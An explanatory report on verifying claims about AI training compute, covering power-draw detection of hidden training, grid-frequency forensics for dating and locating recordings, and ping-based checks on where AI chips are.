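# Physical Signals as Evidence of Where and How AI Training Is Run

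## Claims about AI training and the problem of trusting them

In compute verification, an outside party checks what an AI developer or data-centre operator declares about its chips. "Compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation performed. Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, and these processors leave physical traces. They draw current, heat up, emit magnetic fields and take a measurable time to answer a message, and no two are manufactured exactly alike. Researchers have been trying to use these traces as evidence of where chips are, what they are doing and how much they compute, for cases where the operator has a motive to misreport this.

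Chips attract this attention because they are hard to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that data and algorithms spread easily, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect most computer users. The methods for enforcing such a rule are still new. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, from features inside the chip to interviews with staff, and expect operators to be able to get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

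### Location, kind of work and amount

A verifier may want to check claims about where the chips are, what kind of work they run, and how much computation they perform. Different rules depend on each claim.

The interest in location comes mostly from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, so it matters whether a chip sold to a permitted buyer stays with that buyer. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip companies include technology that verifies location before export. The text has since loosened. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reads the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 as letting the Commerce Department choose among options,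 including on-site audits and ping-based location verification (timing a chip's reply to a trusted server, which limits how far away it can be). Rehman objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic", because an operator who can predict an inspection can move chips before it.

The technology's readiness is disputed. In an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately that the company could implement the measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "potentially infeasible" in March. In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence act.

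A rented chip can be exactly where its owner declares while someone on another continent decides what it computes. Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report that US agencies have been investigating Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, since 2024 over concerns that chips may have gone to restricted destinations. Good evidence of the chips' location would help test that suspicion. It would not address the chip rentals to Chinese companies that Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes as another part of Megaspeed's business. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

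Limits on training therefore need evidence about what kind of work chips are doing. The most detailed recent draft of such limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a long halt to the development of AI beyond human ability. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But people could go on using existing AI models, often on the same hardware, so monitors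 would first have to distinguish using a model from training one. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, outside a monitored site.

Reporting rules depend on the amount of computation used in training. The best-known threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report to the federal government any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold at any level gives a developer just above it an incentive to declare a total just below it, so outsiders need an independent way to estimate the true figure.

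In practice the three claims depend on one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding the chips and showing that known chips are not doing a large training run as separate goals, and connects them through "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a violation. The argument fails if the operator owns chips that are missing from the register. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses two arms-control terms for the two parts of this problem. Completeness means that the declaration covers every relevant chip, and correctness means that the declared chips do what the operator declares. A meter inside a declared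 building provides evidence mainly about correctness.

### Operator, verifier and the path of a reading

Two parties appear throughout this literature. The operator runs the chips and submits a description of its declared work. The verifier, perhaps a regulator, a foreign government or an inspectorate, does not trust the operator and checks its claim. The verifier worries about hidden computation, which is work on the same chips that the description leaves out.

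*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the first full treatment of how a government could enforce rules on large AI training runs at home and how countries could check one another's compliance. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the model in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of each training run, detailed enough for a verifier to confirm that the run produced those snapshots. Governments would track the supply of chips to prevent anyone from building up an unmonitored stock. Inspectors would examine enough chips to have, for example, a 90% chance of catching a violation. Such a system could support a reporting requirement, a ban or a requirement for prior approval.

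This kind of logging depends on the software and firmware of a chip that the operator physically possesses. Later researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on that software and firmware. Electric power is the clearest example of the difference, because a verifier can get power readings in two ways.

An Nvidia GPU measures its own power. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses this measurement as one of nine readings that every Nvidia GPU of the past decade reports through standard software. The others include temperature, memory use and the share of time the chip is busy. Collecting the readings once a second adds no overhead, needs no new equipment and reveals no code or training data. But the power reading passes through firmware, a driver and an operating system before it reaches the verifier, all on a machine that the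 operator administers, so a skilled enough operator could change it.

Alternatively, the verifier can use an off-chip sensor, such as its own meter clamped around the supply cable, and carry the data away over its own line. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also lists an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera beside the rack. These devices pick up side channels, which are physical by-products of computing that carry information about the work. Nothing the operator installs on its servers can alter the readings, provided the sensor and its cable are secured against tampering.

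The off-chip sensor stops the operator from falsifying the reading, but the operator still chooses the workload, the clock speed and when chips sit idle, and so can shape the load until an accurate reading raises no suspicion. Sensors farther from the chip also record less detail. A laboratory probe on a single GPU's power cable can sample ten million times a second, while a meter on the input to a rack or building, where a treaty is more likely to put one, might sample about ten times a second and records only the total for everything behind it. Operators have reason to object too, because a sensor detailed enough to satisfy the verifier may also expose trade secrets. Earlier researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from a GPU's magnetic emissions.

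### What training and inference do to a chip

A current AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the process of finding good values for these weights in small steps called iterations. In the forward pass, the chips take a batch of data, such as passages of text, and calculate the network's predictions. In the backward pass, they compare the predictions with the right answers and work backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. Each chip processes a different portion of the batch, so the chips then exchange and combine their gradients over fast links. Finally, the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into corrections, updates each weight by a small amount, and the cycle repeats.

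Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. A chatbot first processes the user's prompt in a short, intense burst, then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A server handles many such requests together, and they arrive and finish at unrelated times.

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a large training run as alternating between high power, during the forward and backward passes, and lower power, while the chips communicate. This rhythm, called the iteration cadence, repeats about once a second and is in step across the whole cluster because each iteration has to wait for the slowest chip. Inference can draw as much power and fluctuate as strongly, but without a regular rhythm.

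A meter measures how a load varies over time, and the verifier has to infer its purpose. Industrial or scientific loads other than training can also have a regular cycle of about a second. Training can itself include long stretches of inference. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in building a model, the system generates answers and then uses their scores to update the weights. Developers can also split a run between sites that synchronise only occasionally.

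### Watts, joules and operations

A watt is one joule of energy per second. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Parshall puts a server's actual draw in steady work at about 1,000 watts per GPU, including processors, fans and power conversion, and adds 60% for cooling. Sixteen chips then need about 26 kilowatts at the electricity meter, about as much as twenty American households.

The same chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty, and ten thousand would take about four months to pass 10^26, the old reporting threshold. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the peak rate.

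Dividing an H100's 700 joules a second by its 989 trillion operations a second gives roughly 0.7 trillionths of a joule for each operation. A verifier can't work out the exact amount of computation by metering the energy, subtracting the overhead and dividing by this figure, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert compute, stress that it depends on the voltage, where in memory the data sit, the values the chip multiplies and the number format, all of which the operator controls. Format alone makes a large difference to speed. An A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, 32 times its peak of 19.5 trillion on ordinary 32-bit numbers. An energy total is therefore consistent with a range of operation counts, and the verifier needs to know how wide that range is.

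### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector turns a measurement into a score, such as how strongly power use rises and falls at a steady rhythm, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of hidden training that sets off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that does. Scores for hidden training and permitted activity overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more hidden training but also flags more honest operators. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

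In the facility-power study by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector tested on simulated data-centre power caught at least 96% of undisguised training from five-minute recordings, with false alarms on 1% of inference recordings. Suppose a verifier meters 100 sites for a day, taking 288 such recordings at each, and one site trains throughout without disguise. At a 96% detection rate, that site sets off about 276 alarms. The 99 honest sites set off about 285, so slightly more than half of all alarms are false despite the 1% false-alarm rate.

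The alarm counts still reveal the cheating site, which has 276 alarms while the others have about three each. A whole day of data is therefore a better basis for judging a site. When Kimpson and colleagues used day-long records, they set the threshold to give a false alarm on 0.1% of them. At that rate, 99 honest sites would produce about one false accusation every ten days. But this estimate assumes that false alarms occur at random. A site whose lawful work has a rhythm like that of training would trigger the detector day after day, and longer monitoring would only make the mistake look more certain.

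## Grid frequency as a stamp of time and place

Mains electricity is alternating current. Its voltage completes 60 cycles a second in the United States and Canada and 50 in most other countries, and engineers call the exact rate the electric network frequency (ENF). The rate varies slightly from moment to moment in a pattern that does not repeat and is the same across a whole power grid. A recording that picks up this pattern therefore contains a clue to when it was made and on which grid.

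Forensic scientists have used grid frequency since the early 2000s to check the dates of audio recordings. It might also help a verifier check where an operator's chips are. The verifier would record the frequency inside the declared building and compare it with a reference recording from a trusted socket on the same grid. Almost all the published evidence on how well this works comes from sound, video and ordinary mains supplies, which differ from data centres in important ways.

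### Why a whole grid drifts together

Most power stations generate electricity by spinning heavy machines, whose speed sets the frequency. When customers draw more power than the stations are supplying, the extra energy comes from the machines' motion, so they slow down a little and the frequency falls. When demand drops, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Control systems adjust the supply to bring the frequency back towards 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second), but demand keeps changing, so they have to keep correcting it. *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?* (Chuang, Garg and Wu, 2012) gives the usual range in the United States as 59.9 to 60.1 hertz.

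Generators on one alternating-current network keep in step, because any machine that gets ahead takes on more of the load and slows down. The frequency is therefore nearly the same everywhere on the network at a given moment. Catalin Grigoras, whose papers from 2005 onward established the forensic use of grid frequency, confirmed this in three Romanian cities. Texas, the eastern United States and the western United States each have their own network, and the frequency of each drifts independently, so it may dip in Dallas while it rises in Boston.

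The frequency drift shared across a grid is slow. In *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed readings from the Central China grid and found that almost all the variation takes more than 20 seconds to complete a cycle. Frequency also differs between places, but these differences are much smaller and change faster. A change in load affects the frequency nearby first and then spreads, at about 500 miles a second in the eastern United States. A small change may never be noticeable far away. Examiners use the slow drift to date a recording, but they would have to use the fast local differences to find where within a grid it was made.

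### How the frequency gets into a recording

The cleanest way to capture the grid frequency is to plug a recorder into a wall socket through a transformer that lowers the voltage. Researchers call the result a power recording. Hua and colleagues needed only a transformer and a personal computer, and their setup works at any socket. North America also has a permanent network of frequency recorders, FNET, whose time-stamped logs examiners can use as references.

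Audio recorders pick up the grid frequency by accident, because mains-powered equipment hums and wiring gives off electromagnetic fields that induce a faint signal in a recorder's circuits. Even a battery-powered recorder can capture the hum if there is mains equipment nearby. Lamps on the mains also brighten twice in each cycle, once for each direction of the current, and *"Seeing" ENF* (Garg, Varna and Wu, 2011) showed that optical sensors and video cameras can record this nearly invisible flicker.

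These accidental traces are weak. Hua, Liao and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust ENF Estimation Based on Harmonic Enhancement and Maximum Weight Clique* that the hum's strength falls with the square of the distance between the microphone and the source. Moving the recorder shifts the hum's pitch, as with a passing siren, and can destroy the trace. Many recorders and phone apps also filter out sounds below about 100 hertz, including the hum at 50 or 60. Examiners then look for harmonics, which are copies of the hum at two, three or more times its frequency, with the drift multiplied by the same factor.

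### Matching a recording to a moment

Examiners still follow the basic method of Grigoras. They filter out everything except a narrow band around the expected frequency, cut what remains into short frames and estimate the strongest frequency in each frame, which gives a curve of frequency over time. They then slide this curve along a reference recording and calculate how well the two agree at each position. They usually measure agreement with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. The position with the best agreement gives the date and time.

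In a typical example, Chuang and colleagues cut a ten-minute audio recording into 16-second frames, each overlapping the previous one by half, which yielded about 74 frequency estimates. The correlation with a power recording from the same ten minutes peaked at 0.86 when the two recordings were aligned.

The method has settled disputes about when a recording was made. In 2003 the Institute of Forensic Research in Cracow examined a 55-minute recording of a conversation between two businessmen. The recorder's date stamp differed by almost 196 days from the date witnesses gave. The hum in the recording matched the grid operator's frequency records for the witnesses' date, so the recorder's clock had been wrong.

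Examiners had generally assumed, without much evidence, that they needed at least ten minutes of recording. Hua and colleagues tested this assumption with about three years of data from the Central China grid. They took a short piece of the data at random, added noise and searched for it in a longer stretch. They counted a match as correct if it fell within ten seconds of the true position, and repeated the test 100 times for each setting.

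Matching failed for short recordings because frequency curves often look alike. Even without noise, a ten-minute recording had a correlation of at least 0.9 with about 200 positions in a week of data, and of at least 0.99 with about 30. Many of these were probably the right position shifted by a few seconds, since the frequency changes so slowly, but with noise a false match can easily score higher than the true one. When the noise was about 300 times as powerful as the hum, which is realistic for speech recordings, one-minute recordings were matched correctly only half the time, even in a search of a single hour. Five-minute recordings were matched correctly about 90% of the time. Recordings of eight minutes or more were always matched correctly, even when the data searched was a thousand times longer than the recording, and a 32-minute recording was matched correctly in 23 days of data.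 When the noise was 1,000 times as powerful as the hum, matching failed at every length.

Estimating the frequency every 20 seconds instead of every second lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points for five-minute pieces in somewhat milder noise. These results are a best case because the test pieces came from the reference data itself, so they didn't include errors in a recorder's clock or noise that changes during a recording.

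A verifier at a data centre would have an easier task than a police examiner because it could record for hours and would already know the time. It would only need to check whether the curve from the building matches the curve from the declared grid over the same hours, so few other positions in the grid's record could produce a false match.

### Telling one grid from another

If an examiner has reference recordings from several grids for the right date, the same matching procedure shows which grid a recording came from. Researchers have also tried to identify the grid without a reference from that date, from the way its frequency varies. The frequency of a large, tightly controlled grid drifts less than that of a small one, and on some grids it changes direction more quickly.

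*Location Forensics Analysis Using ENF Sequences Extracted from Power and Audio Recordings* (Chowdhury and Sarkar, 2019) describes a classifier trained on recordings from nine grids: Texas, the eastern and western United States, Lebanon, Turkey, Ireland, France, Tenerife and India. The classifier used a few statistics of each frequency curve, such as its interquartile range. It identified the correct grid for about 96% of new power recordings. For audio recordings, it was correct about 82% of the time on 60-hertz grids and 77% on 50-hertz grids.

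Korgialas, Tsingalis and colleagues (2025), in *InterGridNet*, gave a neural network the recordings directly, instead of statistics chosen in advance. They tested it on 100 ten-minute recordings, 60 of them power recordings, from nine familiar grids and some unfamiliar ones. The network classified each 16-second frame separately. If at least 75% of the frames matched the same grid, it named that grid, and otherwise it labelled the recording "none of these". It was right 92% of the time, and most of its errors were recordings from familiar grids that it labelled "none of these". Without the filter that isolates the frequencies near 50 or 60 hertz, accuracy fell to 72%, so most of the useful information was in the hum. An earlier, larger system from the same team reached 96%.

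A classifier that is wrong at least 4% of the time when choosing among nine known grids would be a poor basis for accusing an operator. It could be useful for an old recording from a place where nobody had kept a reference. For a current inspection, comparing the signal directly with the declared grid would give stronger evidence.

Even when the identification is certain, grid frequency can show only which grid a chip is on, while export controls apply to countries. France and Spain share the continental European grid, so a chip could move from one to the other without any change in the frequency drift. The same is true of a move between two American states on the same grid.

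### Finding a place within one grid

Small local differences in grid frequency might give a more exact location. Garg, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2021) tested this in *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals*, using power recordings made at the same time in different cities. They reasoned that a local disturbance reaches nearby places at nearly the same strength, so the fast frequency fluctuations in those places should be more alike than in places far apart.

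They began by estimating the frequency once a second at each site and lining the curves up in time. They then removed the slow shared drift by subtracting from each value the average of that value and its two neighbours. If f(n) is the frequency at second n, what remains, the filtered residual r(n), is:

r(n) = f(n) − [f(n−1) + f(n) + f(n+1)] / 3

If three successive readings are 60.012, 60.015 and 60.012 hertz, their average is 60.013 and the residual for the middle second is 0.002 hertz. Garg and colleagues then compared the residuals from two sites, k and l, over a segment of several minutes:

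ρ = Σ r_k(n) r_l(n) / √[ Σ r_k(n)² × Σ r_l(n)² ]

This is the correlation coefficient again, applied to the local fluctuations. The sums run over every second in the segment. The numerator grows when the two residuals have the same sign, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

The researchers recorded for ten hours in Princeton, New Jersey; College Park, Maryland; and Atlanta, Georgia, which lie roughly on a straight line. The correlation fell as distance rose. They therefore drew a straight line through the two pairs of cities that included College Park and used it to estimate the distance from Princeton to Atlanta. With Princeton as city 1, College Park as city 2 and Atlanta as city 3, the formula is:

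d₁₃ = d₁₂ + (ρ₁₃ − ρ₁₂) × (d₁₂ − d₂₃) / (ρ₁₂ − ρ₂₃)

With 15-minute segments, the estimated distance between two known cities was wrong by about 24 miles on average, after calibration on the other two distances along the same line. This does not mean that the method can place an unknown building to within 24 miles.

Recordings from four places in the western United States showed the same general pattern, with the highest correlation between the closest pair, San Diego and Chandler, Arizona. Golden, Colorado, correlated much less with the other three sites than they did with one another. It was the most remote of the four, and mountains separate it from some of the others, so the power lines do not take the shortest route. The correlation probably reflects distance along the wires rather than straight-line distance.

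A four-hour test that added Raleigh, North Carolina, and Champaign, Illinois, for a total of five eastern cities, showed the limits of the straight-line formula. Closer pairs still had higher correlations, but the cities no longer lay along one line, and grid density varied by region. Garg and colleagues therefore used two cruder methods that each give a region on the map instead of a point. Both require the verifier to have simultaneous recordings from several known places, called anchors.

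In half-plane intersection, the verifier compares two anchors at a time. If the unknown site correlates better with College Park than with Atlanta, it is probably nearer to College Park, so the verifier draws the line halfway between the two and discards Atlanta's side. Four anchors make six pairs, which allow up to six cuts. When two correlations are almost equal, the verifier can skip that cut, which leaves a larger region that is more likely to contain the true site.

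The other method, correlation quantization, turns each correlation into a range of distances. Each anchor then has a ring around it, and the site should lie where the rings overlap. Garg and colleagues drew up these bands from the five-city recordings:

| Correlation with the anchor | Distance from the anchor |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 100 to 220 miles |
| Above 0.83, up to 0.90 | 220 to 450 miles |
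| Above 0.55, up to 0.83 | 450 to 900 miles |
| 0.55 or below | 900 miles or more |

Suppose an operator declares a data centre in Princeton and the verifier has anchors in the other four cities. The site's residual has a correlation of 0.93 with College Park's, 0.86 with Raleigh's, 0.70 with Atlanta's and 0.65 with Champaign's. The College Park value puts the site in a ring between 100 and 220 miles from that city, an area of about 120,000 square miles, roughly the size of New Mexico. The Raleigh value puts it 220 to 450 miles from Raleigh, which removes the southern part of the ring. The Atlanta and Champaign values put it 450 to 900 miles from each of those cities, which removes more of the south and west. Princeton lies in the remaining area, so the readings are consistent with the declaration, but they would be equally consistent with a data centre in Philadelphia or New York, which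 also lie there.

The verifier could still use the same bands to catch a large lie about location. If the chips were really in Chicago, about 600 miles from College Park, the verifier would expect a correlation with College Park between 0.55 and 0.83, and the resulting ring would exclude Princeton. But a measurement error of 0.05 in the Raleigh value, from 0.86 to 0.91 or 0.81, would move the site into a different ring. No band covers distances below 100 miles, because no two cities in the data were that close together.

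Garg and colleagues tested the methods by treating each of the five cities in turn as unknown and using the other four as anchors. They measured how often the region contained the true city and how much of the map it covered. Eight-minute segments worked better than four-minute ones. The rings generally gave smaller regions, but the half-planes were sometimes slightly more likely to contain the true city. Combining the two methods gave the best balance. The test overstates the rings' accuracy, because the researchers had set the bands using all five cities, including the one they then treated as unknown. They suggest that more anchors would improve accuracy, but at the time no public database had recordings from enough places to check.

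### Why a microphone is not enough

The grid frequency captured in audio can date a recording, but so far it has been too noisy to locate one within a grid. Garg and colleagues added noise to the frequency curve from the unknown site and repeated their half-plane test. The results were reasonable only when the curve was at least 100 times as powerful as the noise. At about 1,000 times, they approached the results from a clean power recording.

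Audio falls well short of this. In earlier recordings, the frequency curve was about 32 times as powerful as its errors when each estimate used 16 seconds of sound, and about eight times as powerful when each used 8 seconds. Shorter frames give worse estimates because they contain fewer cycles of the hum. But the location method works best with one-second frames, because a disturbance travelling at 500 miles a second gets from Princeton to College Park in well under half a second, and a longer frame averages the difference away. The examiner can use long frames for dating because the shared drift changes little in 20 seconds.

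*NSA man says agency can track you through POWER LINES* (The Register, 2014) describes German media reports that the US National Security Agency could locate whistle-blowers from the mains hum in their televised interviews. Forensic and industry experts doubted the claim. The noise results from Garg and colleagues support their doubts about locating a speaker within a grid, though a long enough interview might well reveal which grid the speaker was on.

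A data centre has plenty of mains wiring, so a verifier with access could make a power recording and avoid the noise problem. The verifier would then need to check who could have altered the recording and whether the wiring still carried the grid's own frequency.

### Forging a trace and detecting the forgery

Chuang and colleagues forged ENF signals in 2012, but some researchers still treat them as secure. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls them "virtually impossible to forge" because they come from the physical surroundings of a recording.

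Researchers have used standard signal processing to remove the hum from an audio recording and replace it with a false trace. Removing the hum lowered the audio's correlation with the matching power recording from 0.86 to −0.10, and in listening tests the sound was no worse. The false trace was either artificial or a real one from another time or grid, and the usual extraction method recovered it as if it were genuine.

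The same researchers then looked for signs of the forgery. The harmonics of a genuine hum drift with it, but a forger who replaces only the main hum leaves the original harmonics, which no longer match. The curves at 60 and 180 hertz had a correlation of 0.66 in a genuine recording, and an average of 0.02 when they came from different recordings. This check fails if the harmonics are too faint to measure or the forger changes them too. The replaced band may also leave visible seams in a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, and its statistics may differ from those of a genuine recording made with the same equipment.

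A forger can hide the seams, but doing so makes the false trace less accurate. When Chuang and colleagues hid them in 13 audio files, the correlation between the false trace they wanted to plant and the one they could recover fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6. The disguise also made the hum consistently stronger, which gave the examiner another sign to look for. Chuang and colleagues describe a contest in which each side answers the other's latest method, and they do not find a winner. They also don't report an overall detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so their work doesn't show how often a careful forgery would escape notice.

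AI-generated video is another reason to require a reference recording. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) reports that generated video also contains a line near the mains frequency, so a hum is weak evidence that a video is real. A match with an independent record of the grid's frequency is strong evidence, because a video generator does not measure a live grid. Such a match often can't be attempted, because even with an improved extraction method, only 38% of recordings gave a usable trace, up from 10%.

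An operator, unlike a video generator, can measure a live grid. The frequency is the same at every socket on the grid, so a verifier can easily get a reference, but anyone else can also record the declared grid's pattern. If the operator controls the recording device, a matching curve shows only that somebody had access to a record of the right grid. The verifier can remove much of this weakness by using its own sealed sensor, though the result would still depend on the wiring inside the operator's building being what the operator says it is.

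### Batteries, generators and data centres

A power supply in each server converts the grid's alternating current to direct current, which has no mains frequency, before it reaches the chips. Software readings of a chip's power, taken about once a second, are also far too infrequent to show a wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. So the verifier would have to record the frequency from the alternating-current wiring upstream of the servers.

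That wiring may not carry the grid's own wave either. Data centres commonly have uninterruptible power supplies, which use batteries to keep servers running when the grid fails. In one common design, the equipment converts all the incoming current to direct current and then produces a new alternating current. Its electronics normally keep the new wave in step with the grid, but during an outage they set its frequency themselves. A building that runs on its own generators, separately from the grid, also has its own frequency.

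Honest operators sometimes disconnect from the grid. DCD's *A French Revolution*, an issue of a data-centre trade magazine, describes how data centres in Fairfax County, Virginia, switched to backup generators together after an equipment fault on the grid. The grid operator and the local utility then had to cut power station output quickly to avoid a surge. A verifier comparing frequencies at the time would have found that many sites no longer matched their declared grid, although none had moved.

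Operators may also have an innocent reason to use batteries while the grid is working. Kimpson and colleagues point out that energy storage can smooth the power swings that training causes, which are a problem for the grid. Smoothing changes how much power a site draws, which is separate from the frequency of the supply. The incident in Virginia and the work on smoothing show that such equipment is in ordinary use, but they don't show how much of the grid's frequency pattern is still present behind it.

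Where the verifier puts its sensor therefore matters. A sensor on the utility's side of the batteries and generators would record the grid's own frequency but provide little evidence of which chips were in the building. A sensor next to the chips would provide more relevant evidence, but its readings could differ from the grid's for an innocent reason, such as an outage or a generator test. The verifier could ask for records of these events, but they would come from the operator it is checking.

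A large data centre might also disturb the signal that the verifier wants to use. The method for finding a place within a grid depends on fluctuations that last about a second, and local changes in load cause some of them. A large training cluster whose power draw rises and falls about once a second could therefore give its neighbourhood a distinctive signature or disrupt the relationship between correlation and distance. Garg and colleagues recorded ordinary mains supplies in five eastern and four western places, so their results don't show whether either effect occurs.

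Searches up to December 2026 found no published trial of ENF at an AI data centre. In the nearest proposal, Garg and colleagues suggest that networked sensors could record the mains frequency along with their other data, so that a checker could check a claimed location against the frequency at known anchors. They present this as a possible application for connected devices in general and do not test it.

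People who work on locating AI chips have mostly considered methods other than grid frequency. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls detecting a chip's location accurately an open challenge. Besides timing messages, it suggests setting a computing task that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time, and it notes that others have proposed physical inspections. O'Gara and colleagues discuss records of a message's path through the internet, as well as satellite signals, which would probably require the chips' owners to install antennas. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) relies on ping-based location verification. The timing of a ping comes from an exchange with the chip itself, unlike a reading of the grid's frequency.

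## Signal travel time as a check on a chip's location

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the sender. Ping-based (or delay-based) location verification uses this limit as a test. It is named after ping, a network tool that sends a short message to a computer and times the reply. The verifier sends its messages from landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places.

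### From a reply time to a distance

The message has to travel out and back, so the chip's distance is at most half of what a signal could cover in the whole round trip. Let T be the round-trip time, p the shortest time in which the chip could have prepared its answer, and v the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The distance d then satisfies:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark in the city receives a valid answer 6 milliseconds after sending its challenge. If the chip needed at least 1 millisecond to prepare the answer, the signal travelled for at most 5. At fibre speed it could have covered 1,000 kilometres there and back in that time, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. The reply therefore proves that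 the chip is not in China, since Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 kilometres.

The proof depends on the values the verifier chose for v and p. Microwave links and hollow-core fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light, and a determined operator might use them. The cautious choice is therefore to set v at 300 kilometres per millisecond and the preparation time p at zero. This raises the cap in the example to 900 kilometres, which is still less than half the distance to Hainan. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take about 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back, so any valid reply faster than that rules out China.

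Uncertainty about how long a chip takes to prepare its answer can distort the distance estimate more than uncertainty about signal speed. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to sign its answer and the verifier subtracts all 10 from the measured round trip, an operator who cuts the signing time to 4 milliseconds gains 6, enough to hide 600 kilometres of fibre. If the verifier subtracts nothing, an honest chip can seem up to 1,500 kilometres farther away than it is. Distance bounding, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s, is a way around this problem. The chip and the verifier agree on a secret beforehand, and the chip answers the timed challenge with an almost instant calculation, then does the slow signing after the timing ends.

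A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because cables follow coasts and roads, routers queue traffic, and an internet provider may route a message between neighbouring cities through a third country. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply sets a maximum distance however slow the others were. If every reply is slow, the chip may be abroad or may have a bad connection.

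The test also needs a landmark in the right place. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around a landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Near a border, the circles have to be small. If the landmark is 150 kilometres from the border and signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light, only a reply within 1 millisecond rules out the other side. A reply that takes 2 milliseconds does not show which side the chip is on. Excluding China is therefore much easier for a data centre in Singapore than for one in northern Vietnam.

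### Why an operator can add delay but not remove it

An operator can delay a reply or send it by a longer route, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. This doesn't help a smuggler who needs a chip in China to seem close to Singapore, because the reply would have to leave before the challenge arrived or travel faster than light.

This holds in practice only if the verifier takes two precautions. The challenge must contain a fresh random number that the answer depends on, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The answer must also be one that only the chip can give, or an operator could keep the chip in Shenzhen and have an ordinary computer in Singapore reply for it. The chip therefore signs the answer with its own secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the matching public key. A computer in Singapore that lacks the key can only forward the challenge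 to Shenzhen and wait, which takes at least as long as asking the chip directly.

Ordinary pings have neither precaution, and attackers have exploited this. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reviews methods of locating computers by delay that their designers had presented as hard to evade. Researchers distorted the results by adding delay and by making delays seem shorter, because standard network tools don't protect the integrity of their timings. An attacker who did both could forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen spot.

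Added delay worked in those attacks because the methods treated a reply time as an estimate of distance. If 10 milliseconds means "about 800 kilometres away", a longer delay moves the estimated position. A verifier can instead treat the time only as an upper limit, so that 10 milliseconds means "no more than 1,500 kilometres away". This is less precise, but the verifier can ignore this part of the attack because added delay only widens the circle of possible locations.

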